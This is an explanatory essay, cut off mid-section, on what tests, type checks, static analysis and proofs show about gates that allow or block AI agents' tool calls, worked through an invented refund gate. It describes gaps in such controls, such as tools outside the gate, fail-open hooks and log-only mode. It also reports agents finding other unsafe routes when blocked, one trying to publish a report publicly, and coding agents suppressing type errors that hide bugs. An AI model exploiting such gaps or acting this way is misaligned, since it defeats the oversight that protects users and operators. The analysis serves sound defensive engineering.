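# What Tests, Static Checks and Proofs Can Show About the Safety of Software That Gates AI Actions

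## What a gate does and what it would mean for it to be safe

A gate is software that sits between an AI system and the world and allows, blocks or changes each action the system proposes. Products and papers also call it a guardrail, policy engine or permission system. Gates matter because companies now let language models issue refunds, change bookings, delete files and run commands on servers, and the gate is often the last thing that can stop a wrong action. People who build gates support the claim that theirs are safe with several kinds of evidence: the code compiles, an analysis tool finds no faults, a stored set of tests passes, and in a few cases someone has proved a theorem about the code. How strongly this evidence supports the claim depends on what "safe" means for a gate, and the word covers at least six separate things.

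### From a proposed action to a real one

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer describes a set of tools to it, each with a name and a list of inputs. A refund tool, for example, might take a customer number and an amount. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model reads the conversation and may respond with a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and inputs. The request has no effect until the developer's application extracts the inputs and runs the operation, such as a database query or a payment. The application then sends the result back to the model, which continues. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call. An agent is a model running in a loop like this one, and OpenAI documents the same arrangement for its own models.

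The gate goes into the gap between the request and the operation. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write it as a function:

g(tool name, inputs, database state) → {allow, reject}

They attached four gates of this kind to the booking system of a simulated airline. When every gate allows a call, the call runs unchanged. When any gate rejects it, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives a message with the reason instead of the tool's result and can then try something else. Some gates can do more than allow or reject a call. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) also includes delaying an action, rewriting it, and passing it up to a person.

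Some tools refuse forbidden requests, but many run any well-formed request. The airline's cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists without checking whether the fare rules permit cancelling it. Those rules are in a document that the model is instructed to follow, so compliance depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every change. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures they observed with a small model (gpt-4o-mini) left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error, so the task would have looked complete to an operator reading the transcript.

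A gate's policy is the set of rules, in words or in code, about which actions the gate should allow. A gate can make two kinds of error. A miss is an action that the policy forbids but the gate allows, and a false block is an action that the policy permits but the gate refuses. Because both errors are defined relative to the policy, a gate that allows a harmful action the policy permits has made no error in this sense, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the policy.

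### Fixed rules, learned classifiers and sandboxes

Most gates in use today apply fixed rules. *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of AWS's documentation for its agent platform AgentCore, describes a typical design. Administrators write "permit" and "forbid" rules in a small language called Cedar. A matching "forbid" overrides any "permit", and the gate denies a request that no rule matches. The same request always gets the same answer, and a person can read the rule to find out why. However, a rule can only use facts that the gate can look up, and a pattern spread over several actions is awkward to express. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the defences that ship with agents are mostly rule-based and that multi-step policies need custom code for each application.

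A learned classifier replaces the rules with a model that judges each action. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, uses one in its auto mode, which became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It can catch actions that nobody wrote a rule for. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. But the classifier also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's own trial, it blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or the classifier lacks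 context, and that harmless actions are occasionally blocked. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) argues that the delay of consulting a model confines such checks to turns of conversation. That looks too strong now, since auto mode applies its classifier to individual tool calls.

A sandbox limits what the agent's code can reach, for instance to one folder and no network, instead of judging each action as the other two do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* rates sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. Sandboxing is also coarse. An agent that issues refunds needs access to the payment system, and a sandbox that grants this access can't allow a $50 refund and block a $5,000 one.

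Real systems mix these. In Claude Code's auto mode, the user's permission rules run before the classifier, except for "allow" rules so broad that they would let arbitrary code skip it. Many gates also send some decisions to a person, who can also make mistakes. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts that Claude Code shows them. Most of those prompts are probably for routine commands, but Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

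### The reference monitor

The standard list of what a gate needs is older than any of these products. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of the panel that studied the problem. Its central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The panel set three requirements:

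- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

The first requirement matters because anyone who can alter the mechanism can switch it off. The second, that the mechanism always be invoked, implies that any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself meet the other two requirements. Anderson applied this to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system ran, so the system did not meet the second requirement. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it would fail the third requirement, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check completely.

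Size matters because when a system is too large to check completely, the main option left is to attack it and see what breaks. Anderson considered this weak evidence, because if the attackers fail, "the security state of the system is unknown". Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) states the third requirement more bluntly, equating "small enough" with being capable of proof.

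Builders of agent gates still use these criteria. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* claims that its gate meets all three. The gate checks every tool call, uses no model to decide, and computes its answer from a single string. *Agenra* (2026) puts the decision in a small core written in Lean, a language for programs with machine-checked proofs, and ordinary Python code forwards each call to that core. The user still has to trust the Python code, the external tools and the human reviewers. A learned classifier cannot meet the third requirement as Anderson meant it, because nobody knows how to analyse or test a large neural network completely, though the code around it can still be small.

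Anderson also made clear that the requirements assume the system has correctly identified its users, its communications are secure and the hardware works. The list of authorised uses comes from outside too, so a mechanism could satisfy all three requirements and faithfully enforce a bad list.

### An invented example: the refund gate

The shop, policy and code below are invented to show where a gate can fail. An online shop has an agent that talks to customers and can call a refund tool. The policy is that the gate allows a refund if the customer has verified their identity in this session, the amount is at most $200, and the customer's refunds today, including this one, total at most $500.

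```
function refund_gate(call, session):
    customer = call.customer_id
    amount = call.amount
    if not session.is_verified(customer):
        return BLOCK("customer not verified")
    if amount > 200:
        return BLOCK("over the limit for one refund")
    if ledger.refunds_today(customer) + amount > 500:
        return BLOCK("over the daily limit")
    return ALLOW
```

Here `call` is the agent's request, `session` is the application's own record of the conversation, and `ledger` is the shop's payment database. The application runs `refund_gate` on each call to the refund tool and pays only if the gate returns `ALLOW`. If a verified customer has already been refunded $350 today, the gate allows a request for $150, which brings the total to exactly $500, but not one for $151.

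The code reads almost word for word like the policy, but it has defects, both in these ten lines and in what surrounds them.

### Six questions inside "this gate is safe"

Someone who calls the refund gate safe could mean any of the following, and usually means several at once.

1. Policy: does the policy forbid the harmful actions?
2. Code: does the code follow the policy?
3. Facts: are the facts that the gate reads true, and out of the agent's control?
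4. Coverage: does every action pass through the gate?
5. Effect: does a block, or a crash of the gate, really stop the action?
6. False blocks: how often does the gate refuse legitimate work?

The refund policy already has a gap on the first count. It has no condition about whether the customer bought anything, so a verified stranger could collect $200 even if the code had no errors. Other harms are hard to turn into rules at all. Koch gives the example of an agent that handles purchasing for a company. "Purchases above €5,000 need human approval" makes a good gate rule because the amount is visible beforehand and the threshold is sharp, whereas "Supplier rankings should remain fair" does not because deciding what is fair takes judgment. If it were made into a rule anyway, the gate would run exactly as written and enforce the wrong thing. Koch counts a badly placed rule as a design failure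 even when it executes correctly.

Code can depart from even a simple policy. AWS's own documentation has a refund example, close to the invented one, where the stated limit is "$500 or less" but the Cedar rule tests for `amount < 500`. A refund of exactly $500 therefore fails the rule even though the policy allows it. Having a language model translate the policy into code may make such errors more likely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of model-written translations from plain language into a formal planning language were correct in meaning. Planning problems differ from refund rules, and the review gives most of its main claims its lowest certainty rating, so I would not apply those percentages to gates. They are still a good reason to have a person compare the policy with the code.

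Whether a gate has the right facts depends on where each value comes from. The refund gate can read the amount from the agent's call, as long as the payment tool then pays that same amount. A field such as `verified: true` is less reliable, because it is a claim about the world that the agent fills in. This is a practical limit in AgentCore, where AWS restricts the context for ordinary Cedar rules to the tool's inputs, although the rules can also read the identity attached to the login token. Reddy and colleagues tested gates that look up the facts instead. In one airline task, the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids, and the gate checks the booking in the database. With gates, the agents handled the task correctly 16 times out of 16, and without them at most once in 16. Looking things up has limits too. *Agenra* checks that a human approval exists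 and has not already been used, but it cannot check whether the reviewer judged correctly.

Coverage, which security engineers call complete mediation, is Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor. In AgentCore, according to the AWS security blog, enforcement applies to tool traffic that goes through the platform's gateway, so it misses any tool the agent can reach another way. Some routes around a gate are less obvious. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer's application normally isn't notified of a call until it has finished, which is too late for a gate inside the application to stop it. In the invented shop, a second tool that issues gift vouchers would do the same damage as an ungated refund.

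A gate only returns a decision, and other code has to enforce it. AgentCore has a log-only mode that records decisions without enforcing them. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a test in which a developer requested a $2,000 refund that the rule should have denied and received a reply that the refund had gone through. This is expected, because the mode is meant for trying out rules, but if someone forgets to turn it off, the gate won't block any actions.

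Crashes raise the same issue. A gate fails open if its own failure lets the action proceed, and fails closed if its failure blocks the action. Claude Code lets users attach their own checks, called hooks, to run before a tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, on most events a hook that crashes, times out or has a mistyped path does not stop the action unless the user sets its failure behaviour to "block". A hook that exits with code 2 blocks the call, but code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, normally does not. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open so that a bug in a gate would not add false blocks. That is sensible in an experiment that measures completed tasks, but if the refund gate failed open, an outage of the payment database would remove the spending limit.

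False blocks can be very frequent. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution. Their cancellation gate rejected 161 calls, all correctly, but 40 of the 42 calls their baggage gate rejected were changes that the reference solution makes. False blocks affect safety because people go around gates that get in their way. By June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that agents complete their tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe one study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes.

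### Why correct code is neither necessary nor sufficient

Evidence about software mostly concerns the second question. A gate can be unsafe even if its code is correct, and it can be safe even if its code has errors.

The shop can still lose money even if the ten lines of the refund gate contain no errors. The policy permits refunds to people who bought nothing, and the application marks customers as verified whenever the agent reports that they are. The voucher tool may have no gate, or an engineer may have left the whole system in log-only mode. A review of `refund_gate` would find none of these problems.

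Suppose instead that a programmer typed 20 where the policy has 200. The code is wrong, but it lets no forbidden refund through. It only blocks refunds that the policy allows, such as one for $50. The AWS example with `< 500` is a published case of the same kind of error. A coding error can also be harmless because something else stops the action. Reddy and colleagues ran a second test on a simulated retailer whose tools enforce many of their own conditions, so a request that violates one of them produces an error with or without a gate. One of the retail gates had a bug that rejected corrected requests the tool would have accepted. Completed tasks fell from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64, a drop small enough to be chance, and the tools' own checks were still in place.

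This argument holds only if refusing is the safe outcome. It nearly always is for refunds, but wrongly refusing to freeze a stolen card can do as much harm as wrongly allowing an action. So a report of "three known bugs" gives little information about safety until someone works out whether each bug wrongly allows or wrongly blocks actions, and what other safeguards stand between it and the payment.

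### What four kinds of evidence can address

Compile checks examine code or rules before they run and reject those with certain kinds of mismatch between their parts, such as text where a number is required. They cannot show whether $200 is the right limit.

Static analysis uses a program to check code, without running it, for faults such as a path to the payment tool that skips the gate. Finding no faults is the strongest evidence when the analysis is sound, meaning that it never misses a fault it looks for, provided its stated assumptions hold.

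A regression suite is a set of tests that developers rerun after each change to check whether earlier behaviour still holds. A pass shows that the tested inputs still give the expected answers, but any conclusion about other inputs needs further argument.

A formal proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by computer, that code or a model of the code meets a specification for every input the specification covers. The guarantee holds only if the trusted base works, meaning everything the guarantee depends on that the proof does not cover.

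The table sets these against the six questions, assuming that each is done well.

| Question | Compile checks | Static analysis | Regression suite | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | No | No | Only if someone writes tests from possible harms instead of from the policy | Can show that the rules exclude a harm someone has stated precisely |
| Code | Types and shapes of data | Known kinds of fault | On the tested inputs | Yes, against the specification |
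| Facts | The form of a value, not its truth | Can trace which values come from the agent | Only where a test feeds in false facts | Usually an assumption of the proof |
| Coverage | Sometimes, if the language can hide the tool from other code | Can search the code for routes around the gate | On the tested routes | Only for routes that the model includes |
| Effect | Can force programmers to handle some errors | Can find some unhandled errors | For the tested failures, if the tests run the real application | Only if the proof covers the code that calls the gate |
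| False blocks | No | No | Single cases, and a rate only if the tests sample real requests | Can show that a stated class of requests gets through, but gives no rate |

The policy row depends almost entirely on people. A proof could establish that no customer of the invented shop ever receives more than $500 in a day, but it would not reveal the case of the customer who bought nothing unless somebody had already thought of it.

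## Compile, type and schema checks

The refund gate compares an amount with a limit of 200. If the amount arrives as the text "150" instead of the number 150, the result depends on the programming language. Python stops with an error at the comparison. JavaScript converts the text to a number for the comparison, but joins the characters when it adds the amount to the customer's refunds for the day. If the customer has already received $350, the total becomes "350150" and the gate refuses a legitimate refund. If the customer has received $400.50, the total becomes "400.5150", which JavaScript reads as 400.515. This is under the daily limit of 500, so the gate allows a refund that brings the real total to $550.50.

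### What a type checker proves

A type checker finds this mistake before the program runs. It works out the type of every expression, such as number or text, and reports places where the types don't fit. If the code declares `call.amount` as text, the checker rejects `amount > 200`. It does this by applying the rule that `>` needs two numbers here, not by trying sample amounts, so the result covers every amount the gate could receive. Compilers also confirm that each name refers to something that exists, so a misspelled function name stops the build.

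The general form of this guarantee is type soundness. Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, proved it for a small language called Exp. A program in Exp produces a special value, "wrong", when an operation is applied to a kind of value it isn't defined for. This happens only when a condition is neither true nor false, or when a program tries to apply something that isn't a function. Milner defined what it means for a value to have a type so that "wrong" has none. He then showed, for each form of expression in turn, that a well-typed expression always evaluates to a value of its type, so it can't evaluate to "wrong". A second theorem shows that any program the checking algorithm accepts is well typed.

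Newer proofs usually state the result in terms of running the program. In *Set-Theoretic Types for Erlang* (2026), a well-typed program either runs forever or ends in a value of its type. For the refund gate, this would mean the function returns `ALLOW` or a `BLOCK`, or never returns. In most practical languages, a program can also end in an exception, for example when it loses its database connection. A gate whose only line is `return ALLOW` also passes the type check, because `ALLOW` has the right type.

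Milner described the type checker for ML, the language he worked on, as a filter that caught a significant proportion of programming errors. It also rejects some harmless programs. For example, it rejects a program that passes "reverse" as an input to a function that applies it to both lists in a pair, if the lists hold different kinds of items. This is one reason languages let programmers overrule the checker.

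### Casts, untyped code and parsed data

TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, has many gaps in its type checking. The official handbook page, *Type Compatibility*, lists places where the language deliberately accepts operations that the compiler can't verify as safe. Effective TypeScript's *The Seven Sources of Unsoundness in TypeScript* (2021) notes that soundness is not a design goal of the language. It also reports that two researchers found in 2016 that Java had become unsound, so a language's reputation for strictness doesn't establish that its type system is sound.

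The two ways around the type checker that matter most for gates are the `any` type and casts. The compiler accepts a value of type `any` almost anywhere, and O'Reilly's *Unsoundness and the any Type* describes the type as switching off checking for parts of the code. A cast, which TypeScript calls a type assertion, tells the compiler to treat a value as having a particular type. Convex's *TypeScript Type Assertion* points out that the compiler removes assertions, so nothing tests them at run time.

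Both tend to turn up where data enters the program. An agent's tool call is text produced while the system is running, and no compiler has seen it. A common way to read one is:

```
const call = JSON.parse(request) as RefundCall;
```

`JSON.parse` returns `any`, and the assertion declares that the result is a refund call with a numeric amount, so the line compiles. If the model sends the amount in quotation marks, the program has the fault described above, even though every later line that handles the amount is well typed. The fix is to test the data when it arrives and refuse the call unless the amount is a number. TypeScript's `unknown` type helps because the checker won't let code use an unknown value as a number until the code has tested it.

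Programmers can also tell the compiler to ignore a particular error. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes coding agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. When an agent can't remove a type error without changing what the program does, it inserts a suppression comment. Some of these comments mark real bugs for a person to review later, but the compiler no longer reports those bugs. Anyone who relies on the gate compiling without errors should therefore search its code for casts, uses of `any` and suppression comments, and read each one.

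### Dollars and cents

Suppose the payment system passes amounts in cents while the gate's limits are in dollars. Both are whole numbers, so `amount > 200` passes the type check, but the gate refuses every refund above $2. Customers would soon complain. The opposite error is more dangerous because it may go unreported. If a programmer writes the limits in cents, as 20000 and 50000, and the amounts arrive in dollars, the gate allows a single refund of $20,000.

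A programmer can let the type checker catch this mistake by giving dollars and cents separate types. In Java or C#, code that mixes them then fails to compile. Separate types may not help in TypeScript, which, according to its handbook, compares types only by their members. Two classes that each hold one public number called `value` are therefore interchangeable, though giving each class a private field makes them distinct. Even then, the programmer must label each amount correctly. If the code that reads the request labels a dollar amount as cents, the rest of the code can still pass the type check with an amount that is wrong by a factor of 100.

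### Validators for policy languages

Policy languages such as Cedar have their own version of a type checker, a validator that compares the rules with a schema listing the kinds of users, actions and resources. It catches real faults, as in an example from *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) in which a bookstore shows premium offers to customers with at least two years of membership. Years of membership is an optional field, so Cedar's validator rejected the rule until the rule checked that the field was present before using it.

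A policy's validity is weak evidence that it makes the right decisions. Mostofa and colleagues had language models write policies for 228 public software projects, using the projects' code, comments and documentation, and then repair them using the validators' error messages. After repair, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid. The team then ran them on test requests whose expected answers came from a different model. Cedar policies gave the expected answer 82.0% to 86.5% of the time, and policies in another language, Rego, 76.3% to 80.2%. Some of the disagreement comes from faulty tests, since human reviewers found faults in 3% to 9% of a sample. In a side experiment on 12 projects, the team withheld the documentation. 40 of 41 Cedar rules were still valid, but agreement fell from 91.9% to 47.7%, about what random guessing would achieve. It is harder to attribute this drop to faulty tests.

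A failed validation doesn't prove the rules are wrong. Between 41% and 56% of the developers' own policies failed, and in one project the only thing missing was a small configuration file.

The schema itself can be wrong. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets her band members download her new album. If the schema records "band member" as text attached to each user, the members of every band on the site can download it. The access rule is valid under that schema, and no later check can detect the error, because every later check uses the schema's vocabulary.

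### Checking rules against tool schemas

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) applied this kind of checking to gates for tool calls and counted what it found. In their system, a language model reads a written policy clause by clause and proposes rules. Ordinary code then checks each rule against the tool schemas, the lists of tools and their inputs that the application gives the agent. They compiled the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer from τ²-bench, the benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used for their airline experiment.

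Each rule names the tools it guards and a condition from a fixed list. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks a call until its condition holds. For every condition on the list, a person has recorded which inputs it reads and which tools, if any, can release the block. With these two tables, each check only has to compare sets of names. The checks on a single rule run in this order:

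1. **Unsatisfiable conditions.** If only certain tools can release the block and the business has none of them, the rule would block forever. The model proposed rules that required authentication at the airline, which has no authentication tool. The check rejects such rules.
2. **Wildcards.** The model sometimes wrote a rule to guard "all tools" when its condition made sense only for some. The check rejects the rule if it can't narrow it to particular tools.
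3. **Write scope.** Customers should confirm changes, not lookups. The model attached the airline's confirmation rule to eight read-only tools, so a customer would have had to approve a flight-status query. The check removes the read-only tools from the rule.
4. **Argument mismatch.** A condition may read an input that the guarted tool doesn't have. The check removes that tool from the rule.
5. **Self-blocking.** The retailer's policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users. No conversation could have got anywhere. The check takes those two tools out of the rule.

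A rule with no tools left after these steps is useless, and the compiler rejects it. These are the counts:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidate rules) | Retail (53 candidate rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable condition | 5 | 0 |
| Wildcard | 11 | 2 |
| Confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Argument mismatch | 8 | 1 |
| Self-blocking | 0 | 4 |
| All structural defects | 29 | 7 |
| Nonexistent tool | 0 | 0 |

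Structural defects appeared in 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail candidates. None of these candidates named a tool that didn't exist, so checking only tool names would have caught nothing. The percentages count candidates rather than distinct rules, and the model read each policy five times, so one misreading can be counted up to five times. After the compiler merged duplicates and dropped candidates that too few readings supported, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

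Yu and colleagues also compiled a fresh set of candidates with all the checks turned off. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for the airline and 3 of the 5 for retail could not work. With the checks on, every rule could work, but this was nearly guaranteed because the test for unworkable rules detects the same faults as the checks. The checks were still needed with a stronger model. Of the 91 candidates that a frontier model generated from the airline policy, 6 had an argument mismatch, and one of the model's finished rules would have blocked every call to all 14 of the airline's tools.

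### Defects that the checks missed

Most of the faults in the table cause false blocks, which people tend to notice quickly. An argument mismatch can also cause misses, which are harder to notice. Yu and colleagues adapted their gate to AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. In this version, a "forbidden" condition counts as false when the input it reads is absent. One condition, that the recipient is unknown, reads an input named `recipient`, but the e-mail tool calls its input `recipients`, so a rule that applies this condition to that tool looks sensible but never blocks anything. In the benchmark's office-work tasks, five of the six pairings between a rule and a tool could never block anything for this reason, and attacks succeeded about as often with the gate (7.7%) as without it (7.3%).

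The original argument check did not cover this version of the gate, so the team added one that detects dead pairings and, where possible, substitutes a broader condition. On the benchmark's messaging tasks, the team compared two sets of rules that differed only in this repair. Attacks got a harmful call executed in 15 of 105 trials without the repair and in none with it. The broader condition also blocked a lot of ordinary work, reducing the share of tasks that the agent completed with no attack present from 57.1% to 14.3%. The check runs only when the rules are compiled, so it does not cover rules edited by hand afterwards.

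The self-blocking check has a different gap, because it looks at one rule at a time. For example, the refund shop could block order lookups until the customer is verified, and block verification until the agent has looked up an order. Each rule passes the check alone, but together they stop every conversation. Yu and colleagues built a two-rule file with this kind of deadlock from their own list of conditions, and the gate loaded it without reporting a problem.

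These checks also cannot detect a rule that means the opposite of its clause. While developing the system on a simulated telecom company, the team compiled a clause that required agents to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the clause allowed them. The rule passed every check because the tool existed, its inputs matched and the condition could change.

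The team found the inverted rule by replaying recorded conversations in which the agent had worked without a gate. They passed each call through the new rules and counted the refusals in conversations that the benchmark had scored as successful. The inverted rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition refused none of the 44 calls to the tool that resumes a customer's phone line. The fault therefore lay in applying the condition to the payment tool, and deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful protection.

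Replay is easy to run because it needs no new tests and no language model. But the team set the alarm threshold, 90% of calls refused, with this one defect in mind, so there is little evidence about how many other inverted rules it would catch. A conversation can also end well despite containing a forbidden call. The alarm detects only rules that refuse too much. Of the 24 pairings in the retail rules, 12 refused nothing during the replay, which could happen whether a rule is rarely needed or dead.

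### Violation rates and the audit of the checker

Yu and colleagues then measured how often the agent's changes to the database broke the policy, with and without the gate. Because scoring the gate by its own rules would have been circular, they wrote separate reference rules by hand, 16 for the airline and eventually 11 for the retailer, and ran these over the transcripts. The results depend partly on how one reads the requirement that customers confirm changes. The stricter reading, which the main figures use, requires a new "yes" for every change, while the looser one lets a single "yes" cover several changes announced together.

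| | No gate | With gate | No gate, looser reading | With gate, looser reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate as without it, but its task success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which suggests that the gate didn't merely stop it from working. That gain, measured on single attempts, could be due to chance, but the gain was statistically significant when the agent had to succeed two, three or four times in a row. In retail, the number of changes and the success rate barely moved.

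These rates are only as accurate as the reference rules, which the team also audited. They asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether each of 160 sampled database changes broke the clauses that the rules covered. The model's answers matched the rules' results for about half of the changes, no better than chance. The team then checked the 77 disagreements against the transcripts. In 30 cases the model's answer was factually wrong, and 43 were differences of interpretation, mostly over what counts as confirmation. One case stayed unresolved. In the remaining three, all in retail, the reference rules had missed a real violation: a refund to a card that the policy didn't allow, and two exchanges of an item for the identical item.

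The team added two rules to cover these clauses and scored the same transcripts again. The retail violation rate rose from 27.7% to 30.8% without the gate and from 3.3% to 6.9% with it. The gate had not changed, but it had no rule for either clause, and those two clauses account for 21 of the 40 violations that remained with the gate. The apparent reduction fell from eightfold to 4.5-fold because of three missed calls in a sample of 160.

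An independent checker can also make the same mistake as the gate. The airline's policy bars changes to basic economy flights but lets those customers upgrade their cabin. The compiled rule and the handwritten reference rule both blocked upgrades as well as flight changes. When the team compared the two sets of rules on conversations recorded without the gate, all 228 of the gate's refusals were consistent with the reference rules. Only a separate review of individual refusals against the full policy showed that at least four were wrong.

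Some clauses are in neither set. The compiler proposed rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. When given the full policies rather than only the encoded clauses, the judging model flagged another 14 changes in the sample, for example for failing to recompute a price, under clauses that the reference rules leave out. The airline's 2.6% therefore covers violations of only 16 clauses, and the rate for the whole policy could be higher.

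## Static analysis and the faults it misses

Type and schema checks test whether the parts of a program fit together. Broader static analysis also works out what a program could do when it runs, such as which values a variable can hold and the order in which lines can run. The most thorough analyses cover every input the gate could receive, including those nobody thought to test. Most tools in everyday use cover less, and a report without warnings rarely shows how much they left unchecked.

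### Covering every run by approximation

The refund gate can receive any amount, so an analyser can't try them one by one. An interval analysis instead tracks the lowest and highest value each variable could have, line by line. When `refund_gate` starts, `amount` has no limits. The line `if amount > 200` sends larger amounts to a `BLOCK`, so at `return ALLOW` the range has an upper limit of 200 and still no lower limit. If someone asks whether the gate can allow a negative refund, the analyser reports that it can. This is a real fault, since neither the code nor the policy requires the amount to be positive.

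Approximation also produces false alarms, which are warnings about faults that can't occur. Suppose the shop now rejects negative amounts, and the analyser's range for the result of `refunds_today` is 0 to 500. After the gate allows a refund, the application adds the amount to the day's refunds, and the shop uses the analyser to check whether the new total can exceed 500. The analyser adds the two ranges, gets 0 to 700 and gives a warning. The warning is false because the gate has already refused any refund that would take the total above 500. This kind of analysis can't represent that limit, because it keeps a separate range for each variable and the limit depends on both.

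A sound analysis never errs in the other direction. Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying the Verifier*, give the example of a variable whose possible values are 1, 4 and 6. The range 1 to 6 also includes 2, 3 and 5, which is safe, but a range of 1 to 5 would lose a real value. Their condition for the soundness of a single operation is:

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(g(a))

Here a is the analyser's description of a variable, such as a range, and γ(a) is the set of values that fit it. The program's operation is f, and g is the analyser's version of it. The formula holds if every result that f can produce from those values fits the new description that g produces. If it holds at every step, the program can't have a fault that is absent from the analyser's approximation.

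Taint analysis works similarly but uses labels instead of ranges. It marks every value from an untrusted source, such as the agent's tool call, along with anything the program computes from it, and warns if a marked value reaches a sensitive place. If a programmer replaced the gate's `session.is_verified(customer)` with a field the agent fills in, taint analysis could report that the identity check now depends on the agent's own claim.

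### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what any analyser can do. If a property of program behaviour is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others don't, no analyser can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

No checker can correctly tell, for every gate, whether it ever allows a refund to an unverified customer. For any program P, someone could write a gate that first runs P and then allows every request. This gate would allow such a refund if P finishes, and never if P runs forever, so a checker that was right about every gate could be used to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

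An analyser that accepts all programs must therefore raise some false alarms, miss some faults or sometimes fail to answer. It can avoid all three only by restricting the programs it accepts.

Rice's theorem does not rule out an analyser that misses no bugs, though people often think it does. Van den Broek's *Static Code Analysis In Java*, for example, links the theorem to the claim that no analyser can find all the bugs in a program. An analyser that warns about every line misses nothing, and useful tools can be sound too. *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects* (2023) names one, IKOS, which uses abstract interpretation, the general method behind the interval example. The theorem also allows exact answers about a particular program. The refund gate has no loops and only four paths, three ending in `BLOCK` and one in `ALLOW`, so a person or a tool can examine each of them. A vendor who missed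 a fault in such a small gate could not reasonably blame Rice's theorem. In a language without loops or recursion, every program has a finite number of paths.

The word "sound" has two meanings. A sound static analysis catches all bugs, whereas people usually call a dynamic analysis, one that runs the program, sound if it warns only of true bugs (Smaragdakis, 2016). A buyer should ask which meaning a vendor intends.

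### Why most tools leave gaps on purpose

Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, argues that false alarms do less damage than missed errors, so a tool that cannot avoid both should accept false alarms. That is reasonable for a gate, but false alarms take time to review. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) collected warnings from an internal analyser at Tencent. Of the 433 that remained after filtering, developers and reviewers judged 328 (76%) to be false. Because of the filtering, this may not be the tool's usual false-alarm rate, but reviewers who see three false warnings for every real one may well start to skim.

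Most tool builders therefore choose to miss some faults. In their 2015 manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits and colleagues said they knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that didn't make deliberately unsound choices. They described a typical tool as having a sound core, which models all the possible behaviour of common language features, and a short list of exceptions. One exception is `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. A sound analyser would have to assume that the text could do anything, and would produce too many warnings to be useful. Many analysers instead assume that `eval` does nothing unless they can work out the text in advance. Java analysers often treat reflection, which lets a program choose what to call while it is running, in the same way.

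The manifesto calls such tools "soundy" and warns that the exceptions matter because most large programs use these features. In agent software, for example, the model sends a tool's name as text, and the application may use that text to look up the function to run. If the analyser can't determine which names may arrive and treats the lookup as doing nothing, it omits a payment function called this way and misses any fault on the path to it.

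Livshits and colleagues asked researchers to state openly what their analyses miss. But *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that more than half of the papers describing them don't report the tools' limitations systematically.

### How many real faults the tools miss

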